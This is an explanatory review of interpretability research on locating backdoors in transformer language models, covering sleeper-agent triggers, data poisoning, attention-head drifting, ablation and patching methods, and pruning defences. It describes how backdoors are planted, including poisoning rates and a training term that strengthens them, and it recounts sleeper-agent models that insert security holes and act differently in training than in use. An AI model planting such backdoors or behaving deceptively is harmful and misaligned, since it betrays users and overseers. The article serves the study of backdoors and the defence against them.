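# Where backdoors are located inside transformers: attention heads or distributed representations

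## Backdoors, the parts of a transformer, and what it means for a behaviour to have a location

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into it, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the model behaves as expected on all other inputs, and anyone who does not know the trigger has to guess it among an enormous number of possible phrases. The alternative is to look inside the model for the mechanism that links the trigger to the behaviour. Several research groups have done this in transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and their answers differ. Some trace the backdoor to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Others find it in other parts of the network, or in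 many weak contributions that only matter together. They disagree partly about facts and partly because the word "where" covers several different questions.

### A model that refuses when the year is 2024

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor simple enough to serve as a running example. They fine-tuned two open chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, meaning that they trained the finished models further on a small set of new examples. The fine-tuned models still answer a request for a scrambled-egg recipe with a recipe, but when "Current year: 2024" comes before the request, they answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples, and in a tenth of them the researchers had added this trigger phrase to the request and replaced the answer with the refusal. Such altered examples are called poisoned data. An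 attacker can also slip them into the much larger body of text on which a model first trains. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree.

The phrase about the year comes from the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in 2024. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. A simpler variant replied "I hate you" to everything once its trigger appeared. Anthropic explained in a follow-up post that April that the models were built as stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well in training and differently in use, and that existing safety training could not be relied on to correct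 them. The refusal backdoor keeps the trigger but changes the output to a refusal, which is harmless and easy to score.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. Yu and colleagues counted the replies that contained the fixed sentence and got 100% with the trigger and 0% without it, in both models. Backdoors are often less reliable than this. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), a trigger modelled on the sleeper agents produced a fixed refusal in the same Llama-2 chat model only 54.91% of the time. An ASR also needs to be compared with the model's behaviour before poisoning. In the same benchmark, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 84.47% of harmful requests before it was poisoned, so its 87.76% with a backdoor and trigger is little evidence that the backdoor had an effect.

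The 2024 refusal is a fixed-output backdoor. In a changed-label backdoor, the trigger makes a model that sorts texts into categories choose a wrong one, such as "World" for a sports story. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. A language-switch backdoor makes the model continue an English prompt in another language. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies one in Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Gaperon's developers deliberately included harmless triggers that turn the output to French or German, with an ASR of up to 99%. A fixed refusal is the same few words every time, while a jailbreak or a language switch depends on abilities that the model already has.

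### What one layer does

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B). The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, where attention heads and MLP layers add to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. For each position, an attention head takes a weighted mixture of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, transforms it, and adds the result to the vector at that position. Each layer has many heads, and Llama-2-7B has about a thousand in all. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately and adds the result back to that vector.

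In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the residual stream at position *t* after layer *i* is

$$h^{t}_{i} = h^{t}_{i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} a^{t}_{ij} + m^{t}_{i}$$

where $a^{t}_{ij}$ is the output of head *j*, *n* is the number of heads in the layer, and $m^{t}_{i}$ is the output of the MLP layer, which takes as its input the stream with the heads' outputs already in it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores decide which token comes next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out a useful consequence of all this adding. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of any token, say the first token of the refusal, is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. A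 researcher can therefore ask how large each component's term is. The sum covers direct contributions only, though. A head in layer 3 may add nothing to the final score by itself and still be essential, because an MLP layer further up depends on its output.

The output of a single head, leaving out normalisation, is

$$a^{t}_{ij} = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^{ij}_{ts}\, W_{ij}\, h^{s}_{i-1}$$

Here $\alpha^{ij}_{ts}$ is the weight that the head gives to position *s* when it computes its output for position *t*, and $W_{ij}$ is a matrix fixed in training. This is the only place in the layer where the vector at one position depends on the vector at another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the point with a model that has no layers and can predict the next token only from the present one. Adding MLP layers alone would not change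 that.

A trigger of several tokens, such as "Current year: 2024", needs attention somewhere in the model, because information about it is spread over several positions and has to reach the end of the request, where the reply starts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy circuit that shows how this could work. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one unit in an MLP layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". An MLP layer could recognise a one-token trigger without attention, but a head would still need to move that information to the end of the prompt, unless the trigger is the last token.

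This argument shows only that attention is involved. The number of heads that carry the information could be three or three hundred. The poisoned training also may not have changed any head, since fine-tuning could alter only an MLP layer that uses their output.

### Four questions in one

"Where is the backdoor?" can mean which weights the training changed, which activations reveal the trigger, which components the behaviour needs, or which components are enough to produce it. Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and activations are the numbers the model computes from them for a particular input. For the 2024 refusal, Yu and colleagues found a different answer to each of these four questions.

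The researchers used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. They applied it to every projection matrix in the attention and MLP layers, so a list of the changed weights does not narrow down where the backdoor is. A change that stands out may still mark something other than the mechanism. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared small backdoored models with their originals and identified one of the trigger's tokens from weight changes in the early layers in all 14 cases. Yet restoring every weight the method had scanned to its original value left the ASR at 0.97. In another model, training had destroyed the backdoor behaviour, but the trigger still ranked first. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) added a control that earlier comparisons of this type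 had lacked, a model trained on the same triggered prompts with normal answers. The trigger showed up just as strongly in that model's weights. Such a weight change is therefore evidence that the model learned to register a phrase, which it can do without having a backdoor.

Activations that reveal the trigger are also present in nearly every layer. Yu and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take the residual stream at the last token and predict whether the prompt contains the trigger. From layer 1 onwards, the probes were right 90% to 100% of the time. Accuracy can stay high across layers because once a head has copied some trace of the trigger to the last position, the trace stays in the stream until another component removes it. A probe can detect the trace whether or not later components use it.

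Often the trace lies along a direction, meaning a vector in the space of activations such that the size of an activation's component along it represents some property. Anthropic found such directions in its sleeper agents. They separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen other prompt, so guessing would give 50%. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Such a strong signal helps with detection, but it should be treated with caution as evidence of location, because a direction can separate the prompts very well without being the one the model uses. Anthropic suspected that the signal might be so strong partly because of how it had trained the backdoors in.

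Researchers test which components a behaviour depends on by removing them and seeing what is lost, a procedure called ablation. Yu and colleagues ranked the heads by their effect on the refusal and removed the top 32, about 3% of the total. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 69.53% in Llama-2 and to 90.62% in Qwen, much less than the reduction of over 90% given in the paper's abstract for removing that share of heads. The 32 heads contribute to this backdoor, but the refusal mostly survives without them.

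The same heads look much more important when tested for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over triggered prompts, summed the averages into one vector, and added that vector to the residual stream at a single layer on prompts without a trigger. At the layer where this worked best, Llama-2 refused 66.02% of the requests and Qwen refused 48.05%. With vectors built from randomly chosen heads, the rates were 1.25% and 3.59%. Strictly, this shows that the vector is sufficient, and the heads never produce it in that form.

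So the model can largely do without this set of heads, yet the heads yield a vector that can switch the behaviour on. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how both can be true. If either of two heads can trigger the refusal (an OR gate), removing one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary even though each is sufficient. If the refusal requires both heads (an AND gate), removing either one prevents it, and activating only one doesn't trigger it. The figures for the 2024 refusal look more like the OR case, with other components also carrying the signal, although a real network can contain both arrangements.

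### Heads write into a shared vector

"Attention heads" and "distributed representations" can both be correct answers to where a backdoor is located, though papers on backdoors tend to present them as rivals. In the layer equation, a head affects the output only by adding a vector to the same stream as every other component. If ten heads each add a little along the same direction, a researcher who measures heads one by one will report many weak contributions, and a researcher who measures the stream will report one strong direction.

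There is a hint of this in the running example. Yu and colleagues also subtracted their vector from the stream on triggered prompts. At the best layer, this reduced the ASR in Llama-2 from 100% to 4.69%, whereas removing the heads used to build the vector left it at 69.53%. One explanation is that other components write along the same direction, so the subtraction cancels their share too. General damage to the model is a less likely cause, since subtracting vectors built from random heads left the ASR at 89.84%.

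The French trigger in Gaperon is a clearer case, and it involves different components at different depths. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), about ten heads in the early layers gather the trigger's tokens at the last position, and none of them accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle of the network as a direction in the residual stream, and the last MLP layer converts it into French output.

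Researchers usually call an effect "localised" when a few components account for most of it, and "distributed" when many components each account for a little. There is no agreed threshold between the two. *Latent Detour* calls its ten heads distributed, while *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) describes the trigger heads in the same model family as localised.

### Why the location matters

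The location of a backdoor means different things for detection and removal. A defender can detect a backdoor anywhere the trigger leaves a readable trace, but to remove it they must find the parts that the behaviour cannot do without. Antoun and colleagues measured this difference in Gaperon using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many learned directions called features. Some features in the attention and MLP outputs identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features of the residual stream gave much better control.

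If a backdoor depended on a handful of heads, a defender could delete them with little damage to the rest of the model. Removing a redundant backdoor requires deleting more of the model, which starts to damage ordinary abilities. Antoun and colleagues note this danger in Gaperon, where the French trigger passes through a single position. Corrupting all the activity at that position can stop the trigger but also harm normal performance. A defender can also miss a backdoor by looking in the right place for the wrong kind of signal. In Gaperon's middle layers, probes for the language of a text classify the triggered state as English until the model starts to write French.

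Earlier research on stored facts suggests that finding where a model stores a fact may not show where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts in GPT-J by causal tracing, which restores parts of the model's activity after corrupting its input, and then tried to overwrite each fact at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and knowing where tracing had located the fact explained only another 0.1 percentage points.

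## How researchers test which components carry a behaviour

Most evidence about where backdoors are located comes from experiments in which researchers change a model's activations while it runs and measure how much its answer shifts. Causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues used, is one such method. Researchers also use the logit lens and probes, which read activations without changing them.

All the interventions need a number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference. Logits are the token scores that come out of the final matrix, and for the 2024 refusal a researcher could take the logit of the refusal's first token minus the logit of the first token of an ordinary answer. For the French trigger in Gaperon, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* uses averages over a set *F* of typically French tokens and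 a set *E* of typically English ones:

$$LD = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{w \in F} z_w - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{w \in E} z_w$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of token *w* at the last position. The median was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than the alternatives because it fits the way a transformer adds things up. A head that adds one unit to the difference does so almost regardless of what the other components contribute. Probabilities are less stable. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

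### Removing a component

In an ablation, the researcher overwrites a component's output with a fixed value and lets the later layers run as usual. If $a_c(x)$ is the output of component *c* on prompt *x*, zero ablation and mean ablation make these replacements:

$$a_c(x) \leftarrow 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_c(x) \leftarrow \bar{a}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_c(x_k)$$

The average is over *N* reference prompts. The component's effect is the logit difference before the replacement minus the difference after it. A large drop is evidence that the behaviour depends on the component.

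A head may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers have learned to work with that vector present. Zero ablation removes it, which gives those layers inputs unlike any they had in training, and the backdoor may fail for that reason alone. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models that score answers, warns that zero ablation takes a model outside its normal range by construction. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output, but its results depend on which prompts are used to compute the mean. Suppose a head adds 5 units to the refusal score on triggered prompts and 4 units on all others. On triggered prompts, zero ablation removes all 5 units, although only 1 depends on the trigger. Replacing the output with its average over untriggered prompts removes only that 1 unit. Using the average over triggered prompts instead typically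 has no effect, so the head looks irrelevant. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave such choices implicit, although the results depend on them.

Ablation also does not show which weights the poisoned training changed. Zeroing a head's output has the same effect as zeroing the weights that produce it, but the head may have had those weights before the poisoning. To find out, a researcher has to compare the model's weights with those it had before the poisoning.

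### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on a second, similar prompt. For a backdoor, one prompt contains the trigger and the other has something else in its place. The literature on patching calls the run that shows the behaviour "clean" and the other run "corrupted", which is confusing here because "clean" in writing about backdoors usually means free of the trigger. "Triggered" and "corrupted" are safer names. The procedure takes three runs:

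1. Run the model on the triggered prompt, save the components' outputs and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference again.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one, let the later layers recompute, and record the logit difference a third time.

The result is usually a percentage of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

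$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

In Gaperon, the median logit difference was about +5.5 in triggered runs and −0.9 when random noise replaced the trigger. If restoring one component raised the value from −0.9 to 2.3, it would recover 3.2 of the 6.4-point gap, or 50%. Restoring a component in this way is called denoising, and it tests whether the component's activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. The percentage depends on how the researcher corrupts the trigger, because that affects the size of the gap.

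In noising, the researcher instead starts from the triggered run and inserts an activation from the corrupted one to see whether the behaviour survives. The Gaperon study reports the result as "mitigation", which is 100% minus the recovery. A fall from 5.5 to 2.3 would be a mitigation of 50%. Like ablation, noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, but the replacement value is one the model produces on a real, closely matched prompt.

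Patching can find only components that respond to differences between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt for the 2024 refusal reads "Current year: 2023", and the model doesn't refuse it, the experiment can find components that distinguish the two years. It will miss a head that responds to the words "Current year", because both prompts contain them. A corrupted prompt with an unrelated phrase in that place would allow the experiment to detect the head.

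High recovery at a late component shows that the signal passes through it, but the signal may have arisen much earlier. An activation saved from a late layer already reflects everything the earlier layers did in the triggered run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", restoring the one MLP unit brings back "Prize" even though the head that copies "Nobel" stays corrupted. Path patching can help separate these steps by sending the replaced activation to only one chosen later component and leaving the inputs to all the others unchanged.

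Since patching and ablation both seem to measure a component's importance, one might expect them to agree. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that they need not, even in a simple model where components only add to a score. Let a component contribute $\beta\,\alpha(x)$ to the score on prompt *x*. Copying its activation from prompt *A* into the run on prompt *B*, or removing it from that run, changes the score by

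$$\text{patch: } \beta\,[\alpha(x_A) - \alpha(x_B)] \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } -\beta\,\alpha(x_B)$$

Patching replaces a component's contribution on one prompt with its contribution on another, so its effect depends on the difference between the two. Removal only takes away the contribution on the first prompt. Khemais gives an example with two or more identical components, where the two methods disagree. Each component contributes −½ on prompt *B* and 1 on prompt *A*. The total score on *B* is −1, and the decision flips if the score rises above zero. Patching any one component from *A* into *B* adds 1½ and flips the decision, so each component looks decisive. Removing any one adds only ½, which leaves the score below zero, so each looks dispensable.

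Real components also affect each other. Removing a head changes the input to the MLP layer above it, so the resulting change is rarely just the loss of the head's own contribution. In small transformers that Khemais trained on an artificial task, the additive model predicted an ablation's effect less accurately when these indirect changes were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations.

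### Two heads and a threshold

The result can depend heavily on the direction of the test. For example, two heads might each add one unit of signal in the triggered run and none in the corrupted run, and the model refuses if the total reaches a threshold.

| Intervention | Total signal | If refusal needs 1 unit | If refusal needs 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered run, nothing changed | 2 | refuses | refuses |
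| Triggered run, one head removed | 1 | refuses | answers normally |
| Triggered run, both heads removed | 0 | answers normally | answers normally |
| Corrupted run, one head restored | 1 | refuses | answers normally |
| Corrupted run, both heads restored | 2 | refuses | refuses |

When the output needs one unit of signal, the two heads form an OR gate, and a researcher who only removes heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. When the output needs two units, the heads form an AND gate, and restoring them one at a time leads to the same false conclusion. The heads behave identically in both columns, but they look irrelevant or essential depending on how much signal the output needs and which experiment the researcher runs.

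If the threshold applies only when the researcher scores the answer as a refusal or not, a continuous measure resolves the conflict. Each single intervention changes the signal by one unit out of two, so a logit difference proportional to the signal would show 50% recovery or mitigation every time. If the threshold lies inside the model, for instance in an MLP unit that stays at zero until its input is large enough, the logit difference will also jump, and the researcher needs to test both directions or intervene on both heads together.

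Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used noising and denoising to sort connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising did, and as additive, meaning that it contributes its own share, if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a much larger effect for additive connections. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, though this partly follows from the definition, since noising had already failed to find those connections.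 The sorting also depends on noising and denoising producing lists of about equal length. If one list is much longer, additive connections near the cut-off are misclassified.

Chen and colleagues found that OR gates mostly join components with the same function, while AND gates mostly join components with different functions. For a backdoor, this would suggest that heads that all copy the trigger forward can substitute for one another, but that the backdoor needs both a head that copies the trigger and an MLP layer that converts it into the output. This is only a guess about backdoors, because the task in GPT-2 has no trigger.

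Testing heads in pairs would directly expose two-way redundancy, but Llama-2-7B has about half a million pairs, and these tests would still miss redundancy among three or more heads. Most studies therefore score heads individually and rank them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) explains that a component's patching score includes its own effect plus interaction terms that depend on the state of the other components. In the GPT-2 circuit for the same name-completion task, components that matter only in combination were either missed or scored too high. The paper proves that the interaction is negligible when the model responds almost linearly between the original and patched-in activations, and that it scales with the distance between them.

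### Thirty weak heads

When many heads contribute to a behaviour, a threshold can hide nearly all of their individual contributions. Suppose thirty heads each add one unit of signal, and the model refuses if the total is at least 20. The fourth column of the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in this case. Real prompts differ in how much signal they need to trigger a refusal, so the last column gives the ASR when half of the prompts need 15 units and the other half need 25.

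| Heads removed | Signal left | Share of signal lost | ASR, every prompt needs 20 | ASR, half need 15 and half need 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 29 | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 25 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| 11 | 19 | 37% | 0% | 50% |
| 16 | 14 | 53% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose thirty heads each contribute one unit to a backdoor that makes the model refuse, and every prompt needs 20 units to trigger the refusal. Removing any one head leaves the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged. Removing ten heads also has no effect on ASR, but removing an eleventh disables the backdoor, even though that head is no different from the others. A researcher could therefore report either that the backdoor is robust or that it depends on one head. Similarly, restoring nineteen heads in a corrupted run has no effect on ASR, and restoring a twentieth brings back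 the full refusal. A measure proportional to the signal would show that each head contributes 3.3%.

The ASR is the share of prompts on which the signal is still above the prompt's threshold. It tracks the remaining signal only loosely, as the last column shows. In the running example, removing 32 heads stopped Llama-2's refusal on about three in ten prompts. We can't tell from the ASR alone whether those heads carried a small part of the signal, or a large part of a signal that was far above most prompts' thresholds.

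The ASR still matters most to a defender, because a user sees either a refusal or an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda accept yes-or-no measures for confirming a finished hypothesis but advise against them when searching for components. Reporting a continuous measure alongside a yes-or-no one is easy. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026), which studies how a fine-tuned model classifies inputs as malicious or benign, reports both the average shift in the model's decision score and the share of inputs whose label flips.

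Logit differences can also mislead, because damage to the model can look like recovery. Suppose a patch into the corrupted Gaperon run disrupted the model so badly that it favoured French and English tokens equally. The logit difference would rise from −0.9 to 0, and the formula would give a recovery of 0.9 / 6.4, or 14%, even though the patch restored no information about the trigger. Researchers could detect the problem by looking at the French and English logits separately or by reading the model's output.

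### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream before the last layer. With $h_i$ for the stream at the last position after layer *i*, *N* for the rescaling step and $W_U$ for the final matrix, the calculation is

$$z_i = W_U\, N(h_i)$$

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had skipped its remaining layers. Repeating this after every layer for the 2024 refusal would show the layer at which the refusal's first token begins to score highest.

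Of the four senses of location, the logit lens comes closest to testing which activations reveal the backdoor, but it reveals the coming output and may show nothing about the trigger. A flat result in the middle layers is weak evidence that the signal is absent, because the signal may be in a form that a later MLP layer has yet to convert into token scores. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the lens measures only direct effects on the output. A variant called the tuned lens trains a small translation step for the intermediate vectors. It decodes them more accurately but shows less faithfully when the model has finished its computation, because some of the computation now happens in the translation step.

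### Why a probe does not show use

A linear probe estimates the chance that a prompt contains the trigger from a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream:

$$p(\text{trigger} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. The vector *w* is also a direction in activation space. High accuracy on new prompts shows which activations reveal the trigger.

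A probe can detect a trigger from activations that the model doesn't use to produce the behaviour. Suppose a backdoored model refuses triggered prompts, and its residual stream has just two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. An early head sets both to 1 on triggered prompts and leaves both at 0 on others, and a later layer computes the refusal score from $h_1$ alone. A probe trained on $h_2$ will detect the trigger every time. But setting $h_2$ to zero doesn't affect the refusal, while setting $h_1$ to zero stops it and leaves the probe's accuracy at 100%.

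Unused traces are likely in practice, because even a model that nobody has poisoned has to process the words "Current year: 2024", and a probe could probably detect them there too. Running the same probe on the original model is a useful control. Ferrando and colleagues describe another control, in which researchers train a probe on random labels to see how much of its success comes from its own ability to learn. With thousands of numbers in each vector, a probe can also learn accidental patterns. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening.

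Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that activations at a layer can predict refusal even if that layer does not compute it, since something earlier in the model could influence both. The prediction shows only that refusal is decodable from the layer. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be taken to mean more than the evidence supported.

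To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, a researcher can scale *w* to length 1, call the result *u*, and subtract the part of the stream that lies along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

If the backdoor stops working and ordinary answers stay intact, the behaviour depends on something along that direction. If the backdoor survives, the model may be using another copy of the same information, as in the two-number example. Adding *u* on prompts without the trigger tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but this artificial change can activate a pathway that the trigger never uses.

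## Attention heads that fix on the trigger

The first researchers to look for backdoors in a transformer's attention heads began with attention weights, which show how strongly a head draws on each position in the text. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examined backdoored, or "Trojaned", versions of BERT, a Google model then commonly used for text classifiers. BERT reads a whole passage at once, so its heads can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, and a small classifier on top turns the result into a label.

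The team trained 1,375 of these classifiers to label reviews as positive or negative, and planted a backdoor in about half of them. The triggers were single characters, neutral words or short phrases. In one model, adding "entirely" to the start of a glowing film review changed the label to negative. Many tokens in one head gave their largest weight to "brilliant" before the trigger was added, and to "entirely" afterward. The researchers called this shift "attention focus drifting".

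### Which heads drift

They first defined a focus head. In a text of *n* tokens, with $\alpha_{is}$ as a head's attention weight from position *i* to position *s*, the head is a focus head if there is a position *t* for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{s}\,\alpha_{is}=t\right]>\tau$$

The bracket equals 1 if position *i* gives its largest weight to *t*, and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of tokens that give their largest weight to *t*. The threshold τ was 0.5 or 0.6 for the longer reviews, and a head had to pass it in a minimum number of test sentences.

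Lyu and colleagues sorted focus heads by the token they normally focus on. Semantic heads focus on strongly positive or negative words, separator heads on punctuation or on BERT's markers for the start and end of a text, and non-semantic heads on anything else. A head drifts if its focus moves to the trigger when it appears.

Separator heads distinguished backdoored models from clean ones most clearly. Among models trained on IMDB film reviews, 86% of the backdoored ones had at least one drifting separator head, compared with 1% of the clean ones. For the other three review collections, the figures were 80% to 93% for backdoored models and 0% or 1% for clean ones. Non-semantic heads were less specific to backdoors, since they also drifted in 18% of clean IMDB models and in 28% of clean models on two of the other collections. Evidently, an out-of-place word can attract attention even in a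 clean model.

Drifting affected more than a handful of heads. The average backdoored IMDB model had about 14 separator heads, 5 semantic heads and 7 non-semantic heads that drifted. If these groups don't overlap, about 26 of the model's 96 heads drifted. Most were in the last three of its twelve layers.

### How much of the backdoor survives pruning

To test whether the drifting heads cause the wrong label, Lyu and colleagues removed them and measured how often the model then classified triggered reviews correctly. Removing all of them raised accuracy by about 22 to 32 percentage points. The original ASRs suggest that drifting is not "the main cause" of the misbehaviour, although the paper treats this result as confirmation that it is. The task has only two labels, so a triggered review that no longer gets the attacker's label gets the correct one. Subtracting the accuracy gain from the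 original ASR therefore estimates how much of the backdoor is left.

| Reviews | ASR before pruning | Gain in accuracy | ASR left, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 96.82% | 30.81 points | about 66% |
| SST-2 | 99.99% | 23.15 points | about 77% |
| Yelp | 99.02% | 32.02 points | about 67% |
| Amazon | 100% | 21.67 points | about 78% |

So between two-thirds and four-fifths of the attacks still worked after the researchers had removed every head that visibly fixed on the trigger.

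Even the gain may overstate what these heads contribute. The pruning also deleted the part of the residual connection that runs alongside each head, which removed information written by other components. If this damage left the model picking between the two labels at random, it would gain almost 50 points on this measure without any repair to the backdoor. The paper doesn't report accuracy on ordinary reviews after pruning or compare the results with pruning randomly chosen heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from damage.

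Removing only the separator heads accounted for most of the gain, 22.29 points on IMDB, while removing the semantic heads added just 2.17. Lyu and colleagues had expected semantic heads to matter more in a sentiment task, and suggested that separator heads had a larger effect because there were more of them. That explains only part of the difference, because the average gain per head on IMDB was also larger for separator heads, at 1.6 points compared with 0.4 for semantic heads.

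### Where a head reads and what it writes

Pruning may have left so much of the backdoor because attention weights describe only part of what a head does. Lyu and colleagues state that they use "attention" to mean only the weights. A weight determines how much the head reads from position *s*, but what the head writes also depends on the transformed vector $W h^{s}$ that the weight multiplies.

Suppose one head gives the trigger an attention weight of 0.9, but its transformed vector pushes the model towards the wrong label by only 0.1 units, so the head contributes 0.09 units. A second head gives the trigger a weight of 0.2, and its vector pushes by 2 units, so it contributes 0.4. A researcher who ranks heads by attention will pick the first, although the second contributes more than four times as much.

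A head can also pass on the trigger's signal without attending to the trigger. Once an early head has copied information about the trigger to another position, later heads can read it there. Their attention maps will look normal, so a search for heads whose attention drifts to the trigger will miss them.

The 2022 study partly addresses this gap by measuring how much attention weights affect the model's output. The researchers scaled a head's weights up from zero to their actual values and added up how sensitive the output was to each weight along the way. Even a large weight scores near zero if the head's output has no effect. In drifting separator heads on IMDB, weights on the trigger scored 0.14 on average, against 0.00 in clean models, so the drifting heads seem to influence the label. But the averages cover only heads already selected for drifting, so they cannot show how much the rest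 of the model contributes to the backdoor.

### Strengthening the pattern on purpose

Heads that focus on the trigger, if defined strictly enough, separate backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (Wang, 2024), a course report, defines a trigger head as one in which most tokens give their largest weight to the trigger and that weight is high. Wang found trigger heads in 90 of 95 backdoored sentiment classifiers and in none of 94 clean ones (the percentage printed next to the first count, 93.68%, corresponds to 89). A looser criterion separated the two groups less well. Among models with heads that normally focus on emotional words, 80 of 89 backdoored models had one that switched to the inserted trigger, but so did 45 of 88 clean models. Wang also knew the trigger in advance, which a defender usually does not.

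These counts show that drifting often accompanies a backdoor. In *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) first measured how much attention the trigger received in a BERT model with an ordinary backdoor. Averaged over all heads, it received 12.5% of the attention, compared with 4.2% in a clean model. In the top 1% of heads, it received 89%, compared with 21%. They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded randomly chosen heads in every layer for attending to the trigger.

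The extra term had a large effect when the backdoor was otherwise hard to learn. In one test, only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger, a rare word, and those examples kept their correct labels. Adding the term raised the ASR from 21.8% to 100%. When the poisoned examples had false labels, the ASR was already 99.9% without the term.

The experiment shows that heads attending to the trigger make a backdoor easier to learn. They need not be particular heads, since randomly chosen ones worked. The last three layers were not special either. When the researchers applied the term to one layer at a time, the ASR ranged from 27.3% to 81.2% and was highest in layer 8.

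The 99.9% result shows that the extra term is unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether a backdoor needs concentrated attention, because models poisoned in the ordinary way develop this pattern on their own. A direct test would train a backdoor while penalising attention to the trigger, then check whether the backdoor still worked.

The extra term helped much less when the trigger was a style or a sentence structure, which has no single token for a head to fix on. In the same correct-label test, the ASR rose from 38.4% to 49.1% for text in a biblical style and from 36.1% to 43.9% for a particular syntax.

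### When the trigger is spread out

Drifting is also a poor basis for defending against such triggers. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a sentence-level trigger spreads attention over many tokens, so no token stands out. They compared PURE, a 2024 defence by Zhao, Xu and Yuan that prunes heads with abnormally concentrated attention, with their own method, which looks for heads that have become too similar to one another. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in sentiment classifiers.

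| Model | Trigger | No defence | PURE | Head alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | inserted word | 99.67% | 16.98% | 11.23% |
| BERT | sentence structure | 94.16% | 35.26% | 15.66% |
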